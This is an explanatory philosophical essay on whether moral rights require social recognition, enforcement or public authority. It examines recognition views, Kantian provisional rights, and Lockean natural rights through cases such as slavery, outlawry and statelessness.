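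The claim that children have a right to education is about why somebody should have the power to insist on their schooling. Children's interests justify that power, but parents or the state hold it. When Valentini says that she owns the ornament in her closet, she means that she has a power, since her own interest in the ornament justifies very little. She considers dropping the term "right" from moral theory, or keeping it for a loose family of cases, but thinks its looseness is useful in politics, where campaigners can use it to start an argument about who should have which powers.

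Schmidtz's *Moral Rights* describes a common usage that fits the first of these meanings. People who say they have a moral right to something often mean that the law ought to give them a legal right to it. A nineteenth-century woman who claimed a moral right to open a bank account in her own name knew that she had no legal right to do so. In this sense, "slaves had a right to be free" means that there were decisive reasons to make them free and give them power over anyone who tried to hold them. Darby and Valentini can both accept that claim.

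Valentini's papers also fit together awkwardly. In the 2017 draft she says that an attacker can wrong his victim without violating any right of hers. In the 2023 article she follows the usual practice of treating a claim-right as equivalent to a duty whose breach wrongs a particular person. If both are correct, someone whom Ben attacks on the empty shore has a claim-right against him, and the claim that there are no natural rights is false in the later paper's vocabulary.

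Much of the disagreement is therefore verbal, but people who agree on every definition can still disagree about standing, that is, about whether Ada may demand that Ben keep his hands off her when no norm requires him to. Valentini has more recently argued that control over others would have no effect without norms, because there would be no publicly accessible fact about what counts as giving or refusing permission. This is plausible for permissions, since two strangers with no shared signs could easily misunderstand a nod. But refusals are often much easier to understand. A woman who screams and struggles has made her refusal plain without any convention.

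### The objection from slavery

In 1860 nearly four million people in the United States were slaves. Three years earlier, in the *Dred Scott* case, Chief Justice Roger Taney had written that the founders' generation regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". Most people today think Taney was describing a monstrous denial of rights that Black people had all along. The recognition view seems to imply that he described their situation correctly. If it does imply that the enslavers were right on this point, the view appears to be badly mistaken, since denouncing slavery is one of the main things people have wanted the idea of rights for.

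Darby knows this objection, and he developed his view by thinking about the history of Black Americans. His book chapter *Rights and recognition* (Darby, 2010) begins with the testimony of Benjamin Miller, who had been a slave in Missouri. Miller said that his treatment had not been bad in one respect, but in another was as bad as could be, because "I had not the rights of a man". Darby asks what sense it makes to say that people have rights if this never shows in how others treat them or in how they can move through the world. He regards being a right-holder as a status that people have to fight for and can lose.

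Darby denies that his view excuses slavery. A critic can still condemn slavery by appealing to God, utility or virtue, or to rights that people recognise socially even though the law does not. Darby thinks that anyone who believes only natural rights can show slavery to be wrong has an impoverished idea of morality. In Marshall's interview, he admits that he has failed to persuade two of his toughest critics, Charles Mills and David Lyons.

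Other people in Miller's position spoke differently. In January 1777 Prince Hall and several other Black men petitioned the Massachusetts legislature on behalf of people enslaved there. They said that these people, like everyone else, had a natural and unalienable right to freedom. Even Miller's sentence can be read as a complaint that others withheld from him the rights that any man has. The experience of slavery therefore doesn't favour Darby's theory as clearly as he suggests.

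Valentini concedes that her conclusion about slaves is "intuitively hard to swallow" but thinks we should accept it. Slaveholders broke natural duties that rested on the slaves' own interests, so they wronged the slaves egregiously. Their society was also morally impoverished because it failed to give slaves a valuable status. But she denies that a slave had the standing to look her master in the eye and claim her freedom, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought was the special value of having rights. She doubts that an unrecognised right has any value, and asks what good it would do someone in a prison camp. An obvious response is that a duty the guards ignore doesn't do the prisoner any good either, yet Valentini still believes in natural duties.

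"They were gravely wronged" expresses much of what people mean by "their rights were violated". It identifies the enslaved people as the victims of a wrong, so that slavery was not just a regrettable fact about the South. It also implies that the slaveholders should have stopped, with or without a law. But the phrase may not account as well for resistance or for what former slaves could demand afterwards.

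Valentini says that a slave may fight back. People normally have a duty not to injure others, but this duty would demand too much of the victim of an attack, so it lapses and she may defend herself, though in doing so she is not enforcing her attacker's duty. But an overseer who started a beating may soon be in serious danger from the person he is beating. If danger alone cancels the duty not to injure, his duty also lapses once he can no longer safely stop, and each may then injure the other. Valentini could sensibly add that people who endanger themselves by wronging someone are still bound by the duty. But the permission to fight would then depend on who wronged whom, which is close to what other philosophers mean when they say that the slave had a right against the overseer.

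Demands are harder for Valentini to explain. In August 1865 Jourdon Anderson, who had escaped slavery in Tennessee and settled in Ohio, answered a letter from his former master, a colonel, asking him to come back and work. Anderson asked for his wages first. He had served for thirty-two years and his wife Mandy for twenty, which at 25 dollars a month for him and 2 dollars a week for her came to 11,680 dollars. No law entitled them to the money, and nobody in the colonel's circle would have thought he owed it. On Valentini's account, Anderson could tell the colonel that he ought to pay, but would overstep by demanding payment, much as Anna did with the dishes. That is very hard to believe after reading his letter. He was demanding wages, and the complaint that he had been gravely wronged doesn't fully explain why he was entitled to demand them.

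A defender of the recognition view can reply that Anderson relied on a norm the colonel already accepted, that a man who works for another gets paid. The colonel had simply never applied it to Anderson. This is a good reply in Anderson's case, but it implies that a norm can give rights to people whom its supporters wrongly leave out. If the accepted norm covered only white workers, the reason to include Anderson had to come from something other than its supporters' acceptance of it.

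### Whose recognition counts

Green thought that recognition makes rights, but he also thought that slaves had rights. A slave lives with a family, makes agreements with other slaves and deals every day with free people who rely on him to understand instructions and keep his word. Green took this as showing that the slave is able to live in a community for a common good, and he concluded that the slave has a right to freedom which the law refuses to admit. Slaveholders conceded more than they realised when they put slaves on trial for crimes, because trying someone means treating him as responsible for what he did. But people can treat someone as a responsible agent in many ways without ever considering treating him as free. The dealings Green describes prove that the slave is capable of being a free member of society. If that capacity is enough for the right, recognition is evidence of the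 right and does not create it.

A more straightforward possibility is that members of the excluded group recognise one another's rights. Enslaved people in the American South owned chickens, pigs, wagons and sometimes horses, although the law generally said that slaves could own nothing. Everyone in the quarters knew whose pig was whose. Union soldiers took a lot of this property during the Civil War. In 1871 Congress set up a commission to compensate loyal Southerners, and several hundred former slaves won payment for what they had lost. The historian Dylan Penningroth describes in *The Claims of Kinfolk* (2003) how neighbours, and sometimes former masters, testified to who had owned what. The recognition view handles this case very well, because these people had customary property rights before any court would hear their claims.

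The slaves' claim to freedom is more difficult, since they needed it against people outside the group. Darby requires enforcement, and slaves could seldom enforce anything against their masters. Valentini requires that enough people in the relevant setting openly accept the norm, but she doesn't define the setting's boundaries. In 1860 slaves made up about 57 per cent of the population in South Carolina and about 31 per cent in Virginia. If they all rejected slavery and knew this about one another, a majority of South Carolinians accepted a norm against owning people. Treating each state as a separate setting could then imply that slaves had a right to freedom in Charleston but not in Richmond, which is absurd. The answer changes again if the setting is a single plantation or the whole country, even though nothing about the slaves is different.

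Outsiders can recognise rights too. In 1817 President Alexandre Pétion of Haiti refused to hand back enslaved sailors who had brought a ship from Jamaica, because under the Haitian constitution they had become free by landing. If only the recognition of the society where someone lives counts, the sailors had no right to freedom when they left Jamaica and acquired it when they landed in Haiti. If Haitian recognition already counted while they were in Jamaica, then one country's opinion can give people rights in another, and it is hard to explain why Jamaican planters' opinion couldn't take those rights away.

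The view that rights need social recognition differs from natural-rights theory only if it means actual recognition. Its defenders could appeal instead to the recognition people would give if they were reasonable and well informed, which would give slaves a right to freedom everywhere. But that right would exist whether or not anyone actually recognized it, so natural-rights theorists could accept it too. If the view does require actual recognition, it implies that slaves have no right to freedom where their society doesn't recognize one.

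Zylberman (2025), in *Dignity and Rights*, connects rights with recognition in another way. He thinks that rights exist before any convention but, like dispositions, are directed towards something that may never happen. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a right is directed towards recognition by others, and a person whom nobody recognises has a right that has not become what it should be. Zylberman's view therefore shares Darby's claim that a life without recognition lacks something important, but on his view Miller could still have had a right to freedom.

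### Outlaws and stateless people

Medieval English law could withdraw recognition from a person through outlawry. If a man accused of a serious crime repeatedly failed to come to court, the county court could declare him an outlaw. He lost his property and could not sue anyone. He was said to bear a wolf's head, and in the early period anyone who met him could kill him as they might kill a wolf. Judges later restricted the killing, but Parliament did not abolish outlawry until 1879 in civil cases and 1938 in criminal cases.

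Darby can say that outlawry did strip a man of his rights, as the people who used it intended. Valentini would agree, but add that killing a harmless outlaw still broke a natural duty. Her account has the odd consequence that a community can destroy a moral right by turning cruel, though it could never create one that way. She holds that a norm must be consistent with natural duties before it can give anyone a moral right, so a cruel custom cannot give a slaveholder a right to his slaves. But people can take away a right simply by no longer accepting the norm that conferred it.

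The German-born philosopher Hannah Arendt saw something like outlawry happen to millions of people who had done nothing wrong. She fled Germany in 1933 and was stateless until she became an American citizen in 1951. That year she published *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, which describes what happened between the wars to people whom no state accepted as its own. Declarations had promised them rights simply as human beings, but once they lost their citizenship, no authority would protect those rights. Arendt suggests testing whether someone has been pushed outside the law by asking whether committing a small crime would improve his legal position. A stateless man whom the police could expel or lock up at will might get a lawyer and a hearing by stealing something, because the law set out how to treat a thief. She concluded that people need a "right to have rights", which she explained as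 a right to belong to an organised community where others judge them by their actions and opinions.

Hannah Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights" is puzzling if all rights depend on membership, because a person whom every community rejects has no community to recognise her right to join one. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib resolves this by giving "right" two meanings. The right to membership is a moral claim that everyone has against humanity, and the rights that come with membership are legal and civil. On this reading, however, one right still exists before recognition. Valentini could avoid this by saying that states have a natural duty to admit people who have nowhere else to belong, and that those people acquire rights when they are admitted.

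Taylor (2018), in *The Right To Have Rights*, interviewed four scholars who had written a book about that phrase and asked them what grounds rights. Alastair Hunt answered that people can enjoy rights only as members of a political community, and that a community shows its quality by whether it welcomes people who need membership because they have no rights. Stephanie DeGooyer argued that rights cannot be inborn, because if they were, we would never have to demand them. This doesn't follow, since Ada has to demand her boat when Ben is keeping it, even if it has been hers the whole time. Hunt's word "enjoy" is more careful, because a person may have something that others prevent her from enjoying.

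UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, counted about 4.4 million people who were stateless or of undetermined nationality at the end of 2024. It believes the true number is higher, because many governments collect no figures. The Rohingya, most of whom Myanmar's government refuses to accept as citizens, are among the largest groups. Stateless people often cannot work legally, travel, register a birth or open a bank account. But killing a stateless person is murder in the country where it happens, so they are not outlaws in the medieval sense. About half the world's states have joined a 1954 convention in which they promise stateless people access to the courts. The recognition view describes this mixed position well, because under it someone can have a recognised right to life and no recognised right to a job.

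The recognition view has more difficulty with stateless people's claim to a nationality. In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, governments recognised everyone's right to a nationality, but they did not say which state must grant it. Every government can acknowledge that a child born to stateless parents has this right, and each can still refuse her nationality. A 1961 convention partly fills this gap by making the country of birth responsible for children who would otherwise be stateless, but fewer states have joined it than the 1954 convention on the status of stateless people.

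## Kant's view that rights are provisional without public authority

A right to a nationality is incomplete if no particular state has to grant it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that property rights are also incomplete until people live under a common public authority. He argued for this in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. That work covers virtually every political topic he wrote about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*.

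### Innate and acquired rights

Kant holds that every human being has exactly one innate right, the right to freedom. He defines freedom as independence from other people's choices, so far as everyone else can have the same independence under a universal law. Someone can have fewer options without being less free in this sense. If Ada builds her hut on the best spot on the shore, Ben has fewer places to build, but he still decides what to do with himself. He would be less free if she chained him to an oar, because she would then decide what he does.

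Kant holds that having a right is the same thing as being entitled to compel others to respect it. When Ben grabs Ada's arm, he hinders her freedom, and when she pushes him away, she only removes the hindrance. Her right is enforceable in the moral sense, so she is entitled to push Ben away even if he is too strong for her to succeed.

Ada's innate right covers her body and anything she is holding, since Ben can't wrench an oar out of her hands without interfering with her. It doesn't cover the boat once she has gone home for the night. In *Private right*, the first main part of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant writes that an external thing is mine only if someone could wrong me by using it when I am not in possession of it. Ada has the right to her own body without doing anything to get it, but she has a right to the boat only if she did something to acquire it, such as building or buying it.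 Kant thinks such acquired rights must be possible, because otherwise everyone's use of things would depend on what other people happened to want. But he denies that anyone can fully establish one without a public authority.

### Three defects of life without public authority

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, divides Kant's reasons into three problems. None of them depends on people being selfish or badly informed. Kant writes that they arise "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

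The first problem concerns one person's power to bind others. Suppose Ada built the boat from driftwood that belonged to nobody. Before she took the wood, Ben was free to burn it. If the boat is now hers, he has to leave it alone even while she is asleep, so she has put him under a new duty without consulting him. She can't be required to get everybody's permission first, because then nobody could use anything until everybody agreed. Kant's solution is for a legislature to make a law, on behalf of everyone including Ben, that gives people the power to acquire things. When Ada takes the driftwood under such a law, she uses a power that Ben has joined in giving her.

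Ripstein disagrees with the recognition view because he thinks a village custom would not be enough. He asks why a convention should bind someone who never took part in it. Suppose Ben, a castaway, reaches the village with his own ideas about driftwood. The villagers can tell him that their custom works well for everyone, but people may not usually force a stranger into an arrangement just because he would benefit from it.

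This first problem matters less for the loan because Ben asked Ada for the boat and promised to return it. He can hardly complain that she bound him without consulting him. But Kant counts contractual rights as acquired rights too, and the other two problems affect them.

The second problem is assurance. In Rawls's argument, people who doubt one another may reasonably hold back from cooperating, as the boat game illustrated. Kant's argument is about what people may demand of one another. Suppose everyone agrees about who owns what, and Ben leaves Ada's boat alone without any assurance that she will leave his fishing net alone. He is then restricting himself for her benefit, while she can decide whether to do the same for him. Kant thinks people should not let others use them as mere means, and that nobody may compel them to accept such one-sided terms. This holds even if Ada is honest, because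 Ben has no duty to assume that she is, and his security would still depend on her choices. Ada therefore may not force Ben to leave her boat alone, though he may choose to do so out of kindness.

On Kant's view, only a public power that enforces everyone's rights can assure people that their rights will be respected. Ripstein explains that a right outlasts its violation, just as someone who is late to meet a friend still has to turn up. If someone takes Ada's boat, she still has a right to it, and an officer who returns it gives her what was already hers. When owners can count on the executive to return their things, other people gain little by taking them.

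The assurance argument is most convincing for strangers who must each leave the other's property alone. It is weaker once Ada has lent Ben the boat. She has done her part and he has used the boat, so returning it would hardly make him her tool. Even Hobbes held that the second party to an agreement must perform once the first has done so. It is hard to see why the risk of theft by other people, which a Kantian could raise in reply, should release Ben from what he owes Ada.

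The third problem is that rights are indeterminate. The storm has cracked the hull, and Ada and Ben disagree in good faith about what he must return. Someone has to apply any rule about borrowed things, and a second rule about how to apply the first would raise the same difficulty. If either person's sincere judgement settled what Ben owed, the other would be subject to that judgement. Some disputes are easier, since a passer-by can't demand performance of a contract he never made. But where honest people can disagree, Ripstein argues, somebody must decide for both of them. A court's ruling can be mistaken and still be final, because the judge has authority from everyone to decide. The village elder lacks that authority, so her opinion doesn't bind Ada and Ben even if she is wiser than any judge.

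Ripstein holds that the legislature, the courts and the executive each need the other two. Without enforcement, people who obeyed the law would again be restricting themselves with no assurance that others would do the same. Police and judges would impose their own choices if there were no legislature, and disputes over what the law required would go unresolved if there were no courts. The legislature comes closest to creating property rights, while the courts settle their content. The executive provides assurance and enforcement, though none of the three arguments requires an army.

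### Provisional and conclusive rights

Before these institutions exist, Ada's right to the boat is provisional. On Ripstein's account, she may use force to keep it while she is in it or holding it, because taking it would interfere with her body. Her possession also gives her a title that a future public authority could make conclusive, meaning enforceable against everyone under a common law. Until then, if Ben has the boat and she tries to drag it away, he may resist.

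Kant calls provisional acquisition true acquisition, which suggests that Ada already has the right and lacks only security. Ripstein is stricter. He writes that if Ada may pull and her opponent may pull back, then neither has "a right, properly speaking". His conclusion is close to the enforcement view about property, but his reasoning depends on who is entitled to use force, not on Ada's chances of winning the struggle.

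The innate right is not provisional. Ada needed no act to establish it, and nobody can take her body away while she is elsewhere. Ben therefore wrongs her if he hits her on the empty shore, and she may fight him off. Even this right has gaps without a court. Two people may each honestly believe the other is the attacker, and neither has to defer to the other's judgement. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, for example if Ben startles Ada with a shout while she stands at the edge of a cliff.

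Ripstein accepts a harsher consequence, that Ada has no enforceable right to compensation if Ben breaks her arm and runs away, because nobody has conclusive title to the things he would have to pay with. Most people would surely say that he owes her something, at least fish while the arm heals. A Kantian can call this a duty of virtue, but that gives it the same status as charity.

Kant derives from the three defects a duty to leave the state of nature, meaning life without public authority, and enter what he calls a civil condition. The duty applies to people who can't avoid dealing with one another, and each may force the others to join. If they prefer to keep feuding, they do each other no wrong when they raid each other's stores, but they do "wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to stay in a condition where nobody's property is secure. Kant's duty is more demanding than Rawls's natural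 duty of justice, which requires people to help set up just institutions but does not say that their neighbours may force them to join.

### Simmons's objections

The American philosopher A. John Simmons follows the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought that people could own things before any state existed. Simmons denies that acquisition needs public authorisation. He observes that people often impose duties on others without asking, as when someone takes over a public tennis court to practise her serve, registers a patent, or buys the rare stamp that other collectors were saving for.

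Ripstein has a good reply to these examples. Public courts and patents already depend on public institutions. The stamp buyer gives nobody a new duty, because the other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when the dealer owned it. But Ripstein concedes that when Ada moves to another part of the beach, Ben's duty not to shove her aside there is an old duty applied to a new place. A Lockean can build on this. Perhaps people also have an old duty not to take what someone else has made and still uses, which would apply to the boat as soon as Ada finished it. Ripstein can point out that the boat is off limits even when she is miles away, but such a duty would require that too. The disagreement is over whether anyone has this duty, and the fact that Ada acted alone doesn't settle it.

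His other objection is about consent. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) distinguishes justification from legitimacy, which he thinks Kantians confuse. A type of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and preferable to every feasible way of living without a state. A particular state is legitimate if it has a right to rule particular people, which on the Lockean view depends on whether they actually consented. Suppose a hundred settlers land near Ada's hut and set up a fair court with honest constables. Even if they convince her that courts are good, she can still ask what gives them authority over her.

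Kantians can't justify a common court to Ada by saying that it will make her richer or more comfortable. *Kant on Property Rights and the State* explains that if people have a right to freedom, others may restrict it only for the sake of freedom itself. So the settlers must argue that without a common court, neither they nor Ada can have secure rights.

A review of *Boundaries of Authority*, a later book by Simmons, applies this answer to a larger case. Simmons imagines the United States moving its border a few miles into Mexico, governing the new strip fairly and making the inhabitants citizens. The inhabitants would still have a serious complaint. The reviewer replies that Kant's argument would not permit the annexation, since Americans can have secure rights without ruling any Mexicans. The argument permits force only where other people's freedom depends on it, as with an anarchist who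 lives among neighbours and rejects every court. An unwilling minority should have its own state if that state would be at least minimally just and could feasibly last.

The reviewer argues that the Kantian account fits common judgements about empire better than Simmons's view does. If legitimacy requires consent, a Liverpool shopkeeper who never agreed to British rule had the same complaint as an Indian under the Empire. On the Kantian account, the Indian had a stronger complaint, because Indian independence would not have threatened anyone's rights in Britain. That seems right, but the account leaves a gap in Ada's case. It implies that she and the settlers must share a court, but not that it must be the settlers' court. If the settlers set up the court, they are private people deciding for someone they have not consulted, which on Kant's view Ada could not do with the driftwood. A Kantian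 has to reply that setting up a court is different because it secures the rights of the person it binds.

The central notion of freedom is disputed. *Kant, Ripstein and the circle of freedom* argues that Ripstein's reasoning is circular, because he grounds all rights in independence of others' choices when that idea already presupposes an account of rights. If Ben pushes off in the boat and Ada pulls him back, one of them is interfering with the other, but it seems we must know whose boat it is before we can say which. The objection is weaker when the interference is with someone's body, because it is much easier to say whose body it is than whose boat.

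### States without a state above them

States have no common legislature, police or compulsory court, so on Kant's view they stand towards one another much as Ada and Ben do on the shore. He accordingly writes in the *Doctrine of Right* that what states acquire remains provisional until they form a universal association, and that acquisition of land can never be fully conclusive until the agreement behind it includes the whole human race. Taken strictly, this means that all land ownership so far has been provisional.

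In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposes a voluntary league of states rather than a world government, which he fears would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He also wants states to abolish standing armies over time, though citizens may train to defend their country. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he describes a congress where states would settle disputes as if by lawsuit, and which any of them could leave.

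Kant thinks a voluntary court is enough for France and Prussia but not for a village, because a state already has a lawful constitution inside its borders and outsiders may not force it under another one. On Ripstein's reading, Kant concludes only that nations must take their disputes to a court because their claims are parallel to a person's right to her own body. That parallel works for a country defending its territory, but not for treaties and debts, which states acquire by agreement, as Brazil acquired its claims about cotton subsidies. Either those claims are all provisional, or a court without police can make an acquired right definite enough to be more than provisional.

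### Rights without a title to coerce

In *Rethinking Rights* (2025), Pallikkathayil keeps Kant's picture of rights as a relation between agents who share a world but drops his premise that every right is a permission to use force. On this proposal, someone has a claim-right to a thing exactly when another person has a duty to make or leave it available for her potential actions. Ben's duty to return the boat, for example, is a duty to make it available for whatever Ada may want to do with it, even if she only leaves it on the sand. People in Hobbes's state of nature owe one another no duties of this kind.

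Pallikkathayil denies that a right-holder must be able to waive, transfer or enforce the duty. In her example, the next person on the sign-up sheet for a library computer has a right to it during her slot, though she may have no power to give the slot away or to compel anyone to get up. The example separates having a right from being permitted to use force, but it is not a case of a right without institutions, because it assumes a library with a sign-up sheet. If Pallikkathayil is correct, Kant's second defect shows at most that Ada may not drag the boat out of Ben's hands, and Ben could still owe it to her as a matter of right.

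### O'Neill on rights to goods and services

A duty to provide something is harder to assign than a duty to leave it alone. Onora O'Neill, who works in Kant's tradition, argues in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) that this difference determines which rights can exist without institutions. Suppose a hundred families live on the shore and Ada is starving. If nobody feeds her, she can't name the family that failed in its duty, because any of them could have helped and none was assigned to help her. O'Neill concludes that rights to goods and services don't exist without institutions behind them. The families do have a duty to help people in need, but each may choose whom to help and how, so Ada can't claim a meal from any one of them.

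Valentini, who rejects natural rights altogether, thinks that critics of this argument have succeeded. Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) challenges the contrast by arguing that every basic right involves duties not to deprive people of something, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. A right against assault therefore leaves open who must patrol the streets and who must nurse the injured, while a right to food forbids some things that anyone can identify. Shue describes a landowner who switches his fields from black beans to flowers for export. Labourers lose their jobs, beans become dearer, and children go hungry. People can work out who caused this without a ministry of food. Shue's argument narrows the contrast but does not remove it, because O'Neill can still reply that a person who refrains from assault has done all that the basic duty requires, whereas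 nobody feeds Ada by refraining from something.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepts that some duties are not assigned to anyone in particular, but he holds that the corresponding rights still exist. In "Elements of a Theory of Human Rights" (2004) he discusses the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when neighbours reportedly heard her screams and did nothing. Newspapers exaggerated how many of them had understood what was happening, but the example doesn't depend on the number. The murderer broke a precise duty not to attack her. In Sen's view, anyone who could have helped but ignored her also broke a looser duty to give reasonable consideration to what they could do. This looser duty explains why a starving person may complain when a whole village ignores her. It doesn't entitle her to a meal, because each family might consider her case seriously and conclude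 that another was better placed to help.

Tasioulas questions the order of O'Neill's argument. Following Raz, he thinks an interest can ground a right, which then justifies duties that vary with the circumstances. On this view, a child can have a right to education before anyone has worked out whether her parents, the village or the government must pay the teacher, and her right would be a reason for them to work it out. O'Neill would call this a good case for creating a right, and on a strict Hohfeldian definition she has a point, since no one yet owes the child a lesson. But if the villagers owe it to the child to make some arrangement, she already has a claim against them, though not yet a claim to a particular teacher.

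O'Neill's argument does establish that somebody needs to settle who owes what. This is the second of the four roles that institutions can play, and it doesn't require force. The families on the shore could draw up a rota for feeding anyone who can't fish. Ada would then know which family to ask each evening, even if the shore had no constable to make them feed her.

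## The view that people have rights before any institution

The families' rota would give Ada a claim to supper that she did not have before. On the natural-rights view, people also have some claims that do not come from any rota, custom or court.

### Rights in Locke's state of nature

The classic statement of the view is Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke holds that people without a common government still live under a law of nature, which they can discover by reason. It forbids anyone to harm another person's "life, health, liberty, or possessions". People also owe it to one another as human beings, not as members of a society, to keep their promises, so Ben owes Ada the boat even on the empty shore.

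Locke sounds close to the enforcement view when he says the law of nature would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, but he concludes that everyone may enforce it. Since people are naturally equal, if one of them may punish a thief, all of them may. They may punish only as far as reparation and deterrence require.

He admits that this will seem a "very strange doctrine" and defends it by asking how a country can punish a visiting foreigner who never agreed to its laws. He argues that English magistrates can have no more power over the visitor than any person naturally has over another. But he undermines this argument later in the book by saying that merely travelling on a country's roads counts as tacit consent to its government. If so, the visitor's consent could explain the magistrates' power without any natural right to punish.

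Locke separates the right to punish from the right to reparation. If Ben smashes Ada's boat, anyone on the shore may punish him, but only Ada may demand a new one, though a passer-by who thinks her demand is just may help her collect it. Even under a government, a magistrate may pardon a criminal for the public good but cannot cancel what he owes his victim, because only she can release him from that debt.

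In chapter 9 Locke explains why people with all these rights would want a government. They lack three things:

- a settled and known law, because people who could discover the law of nature often fail to study it or bend it in their own favour;
- a known and impartial judge, because people are too lenient with themselves and their friends, and too harsh with others;
- the power to carry out a just sentence, because offenders resist and may hurt anyone who tries to punish them.

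A legislature and judges would settle what Ada's rights require, and an executive would enforce them. Together they would also give her some assurance in advance that others will respect her rights. They would not create her claim that Ben not rob her, since they are set up to protect such claims. Locke also lets governments regulate property by law, but he denies that they are the source of people's rights.

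Locke also denies that every ruler improves on the state of nature. If the trouble there is that people judge their own cases, an absolute monarch makes it worse, because he judges his own case and nobody may question him. Without a government, someone who judges wrongly has to answer to everyone else. The argument for impartial judges therefore doesn't support a police force that answers only to itself.

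### Protection for hire

The American philosopher Robert Nozick began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with Locke's state of nature and asked what people could do there short of founding a state. Neighbours might agree to come when one of them called for help. But they would always be on call, and a quarrelsome member could drag the rest into his feuds. Some people would therefore set up firms that sold protection, investigating complaints, judging them and collecting compensation. A firm would have only the rights that its clients had handed over to it.

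Suppose Ada and Ben hire different firms, and the firms disagree about the boat. Nozick describes three possible outcomes. One firm may win most of the fights, so the loser's clients switch to it. Each may win near its own headquarters, so people move or switch firms until each firm has its own territory. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree to obey a common court, because constant fighting is expensive. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thinks protection tends towards this because a firm's protection is worth less if a rival can defeat it, whereas a boat still floats when better ones are for sale.

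Some people will not have hired a protection firm and will want to enforce their own rights. Nozick argues that the dominant firm may stop them from using unreliable methods against its clients, who might be innocent. This makes it harder for them to protect themselves, so the firm must compensate them, and the cheapest way may be to protect them too. The firm then becomes a minimal state without anyone having intended to found one.

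The economist David Friedman and other defenders of private protection doubt that one firm would have to dominate, because rival firms could settle their clients' disputes by arbitration and remain separate businesses. Nozick counts firms that accept a common court as a single federal system, so part of this disagreement is about what to call the result. Anyone who thinks enforcement requires one body to hold all the force has to show that arbitration between rival firms would break down.

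Nozick's story describes how rights could have come before enforcement. He assumes from the start that the clients had rights, so the story doesn't show that they did, and he admits that he offers no complete theory of the moral basis of rights. Thomas Nagel titled his 1975 review of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* "Libertarianism Without Foundations".

### What the rights could rest on

Locke based natural rights largely on theology. He argued that people are God's workmanship and therefore his property, so they may not destroy one another. He also observed that people share the same faculties, and that nothing suggests some exist for others' use. A reader who doesn't believe in God can accept this second reason, but it needs a further premise to explain why these facts about people give them rights. Rawls also needed such a premise when he based natural rights on people's moral capacities.

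Hart (1955), in *Are there any natural rights?*, tried to do without a foundation of this kind. He argued that if there are any moral rights at all, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of everyone to be free. It belongs to every adult capable of choice, and it has two parts. Others must not coerce or restrain her, except to prevent coercion or restraint. And she is at liberty to do anything that does not coerce, restrain or aim to injure other people. The argument goes roughly like this:

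1. Someone who has a moral right has a moral justification for limiting another person's freedom.
2. Some rights arise from particular dealings between people. Ada may insist that Ben return the boat because he promised to.
3. Ada has to mention the promise because she would not be entitled to control what Ben does without some such reason.
4. Other rights are general, such as the right to say what one thinks. People assert them when somebody interferes with them and has no such reason.
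5. So anyone who asserts a right of either kind assumes that people have an equal right to be free from interference unless there is a special justification for it.

According to notes for a Pomona College course on rights, this argument cannot refute someone who rejects all rights. Hart accepted that a moral code could consist of commands and contain no rights. He aimed his argument at people who already believe in some moral rights, including those who think the village custom gives Ada a moral right to her boat. If the custom justifies limiting Ben's freedom, they have to explain why the limit needed justifying. They could answer that Ada has a duty not to interfere with Ben without good reason, but that Ben has no matching claim.

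The word "equal" is harder to justify. One objection, from Pomona College, is that other rights imply only that people have some freedom, not that they all have the same amount. A medieval lord might think he needs a weighty reason to restrict another lord but only a trivial one to restrict a serf, and still keep his promises to both. To rule this out, Hart needs the premise that everyone's freedom matters equally, which is much of what he set out to prove. He later decided that the main argument was mistaken and left the article out of a 1983 volume of his essays.

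Zylberman treats dignity and rights as basic ideas that people can understand only together. He thinks philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of foundation by trying to explain rights through something simpler, such as interests, choices or conventions. He uses "dignity" to mean the worth of a person, which is not comparative in the way merit is. One toaster can have more merit than another because it toasts better. Rights specify how someone with dignity may act and how others must treat her, for example that they may not torture or deceive her. What rights require in detail can vary with time and place, but their validity doesn't depend on convention.

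He compares rights to dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. On this account, a right becomes fully actual only when others recognise it, so their recognition can matter a great deal even though it does not determine whether the right exists.

Zylberman also uses Hohfeld's pairing of duties with claims to argue against the view that conventions create all rights. On that view, slaves whom no convention protected had no claims, so no one owed them any duties. If people can be wronged only when someone breaks a duty owed to them, then the slaves' owners did not wrong them. Valentini avoids this conclusion in her 2017 draft only by denying that wronging someone always involves violating a right.

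Zylberman's own account is circular, since it uses rights to explain dignity and dignity to explain rights. He accepts this because he isn't trying to reduce either idea to something else. The circularity is reasonable if the aim is to understand the two ideas, but the account gives a sceptic no reason to believe that anyone has dignity. He also leaves open exactly who has dignity and which rights follow from it.

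However, the demand for foundations is not unique to rights. Valentini believes in natural duties that rest on people's weighty interests, and a sceptic can ask why those interests put anybody under a duty. In *The Realm of Rights*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) starts from particular judgements that she expects her readers to share, rather than building morality from scratch. One is that someone who has freely promised a friend a banana ought to hand it over if he can do so easily and without burdening anyone. She uses such judgements as data and looks for the theory of rights that best explains them. This won't persuade someone who doubts every moral judgement, but people who think slaveholders broke their duties can't consistently share that doubt.

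### Property and disagreement

Believers in natural rights largely agree that people have a natural right not to be assaulted, but they disagree about property. The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues against what he calls the legalist view, on which laws create property rights. The dispute matters in arguments about taxation because, if the law alone decides what belongs to whom, taxpayers can't complain that a tax law takes what was already theirs.

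A 2024 post on Econlib, an economics website, retells Huemer's example of a hermit who lives outside any government's jurisdiction. A visitor who takes the hermit's things without permission seems to wrong him, although no law forbids it. The post adds that no social conventions apply there either, which makes the example also a problem for the recognition view.

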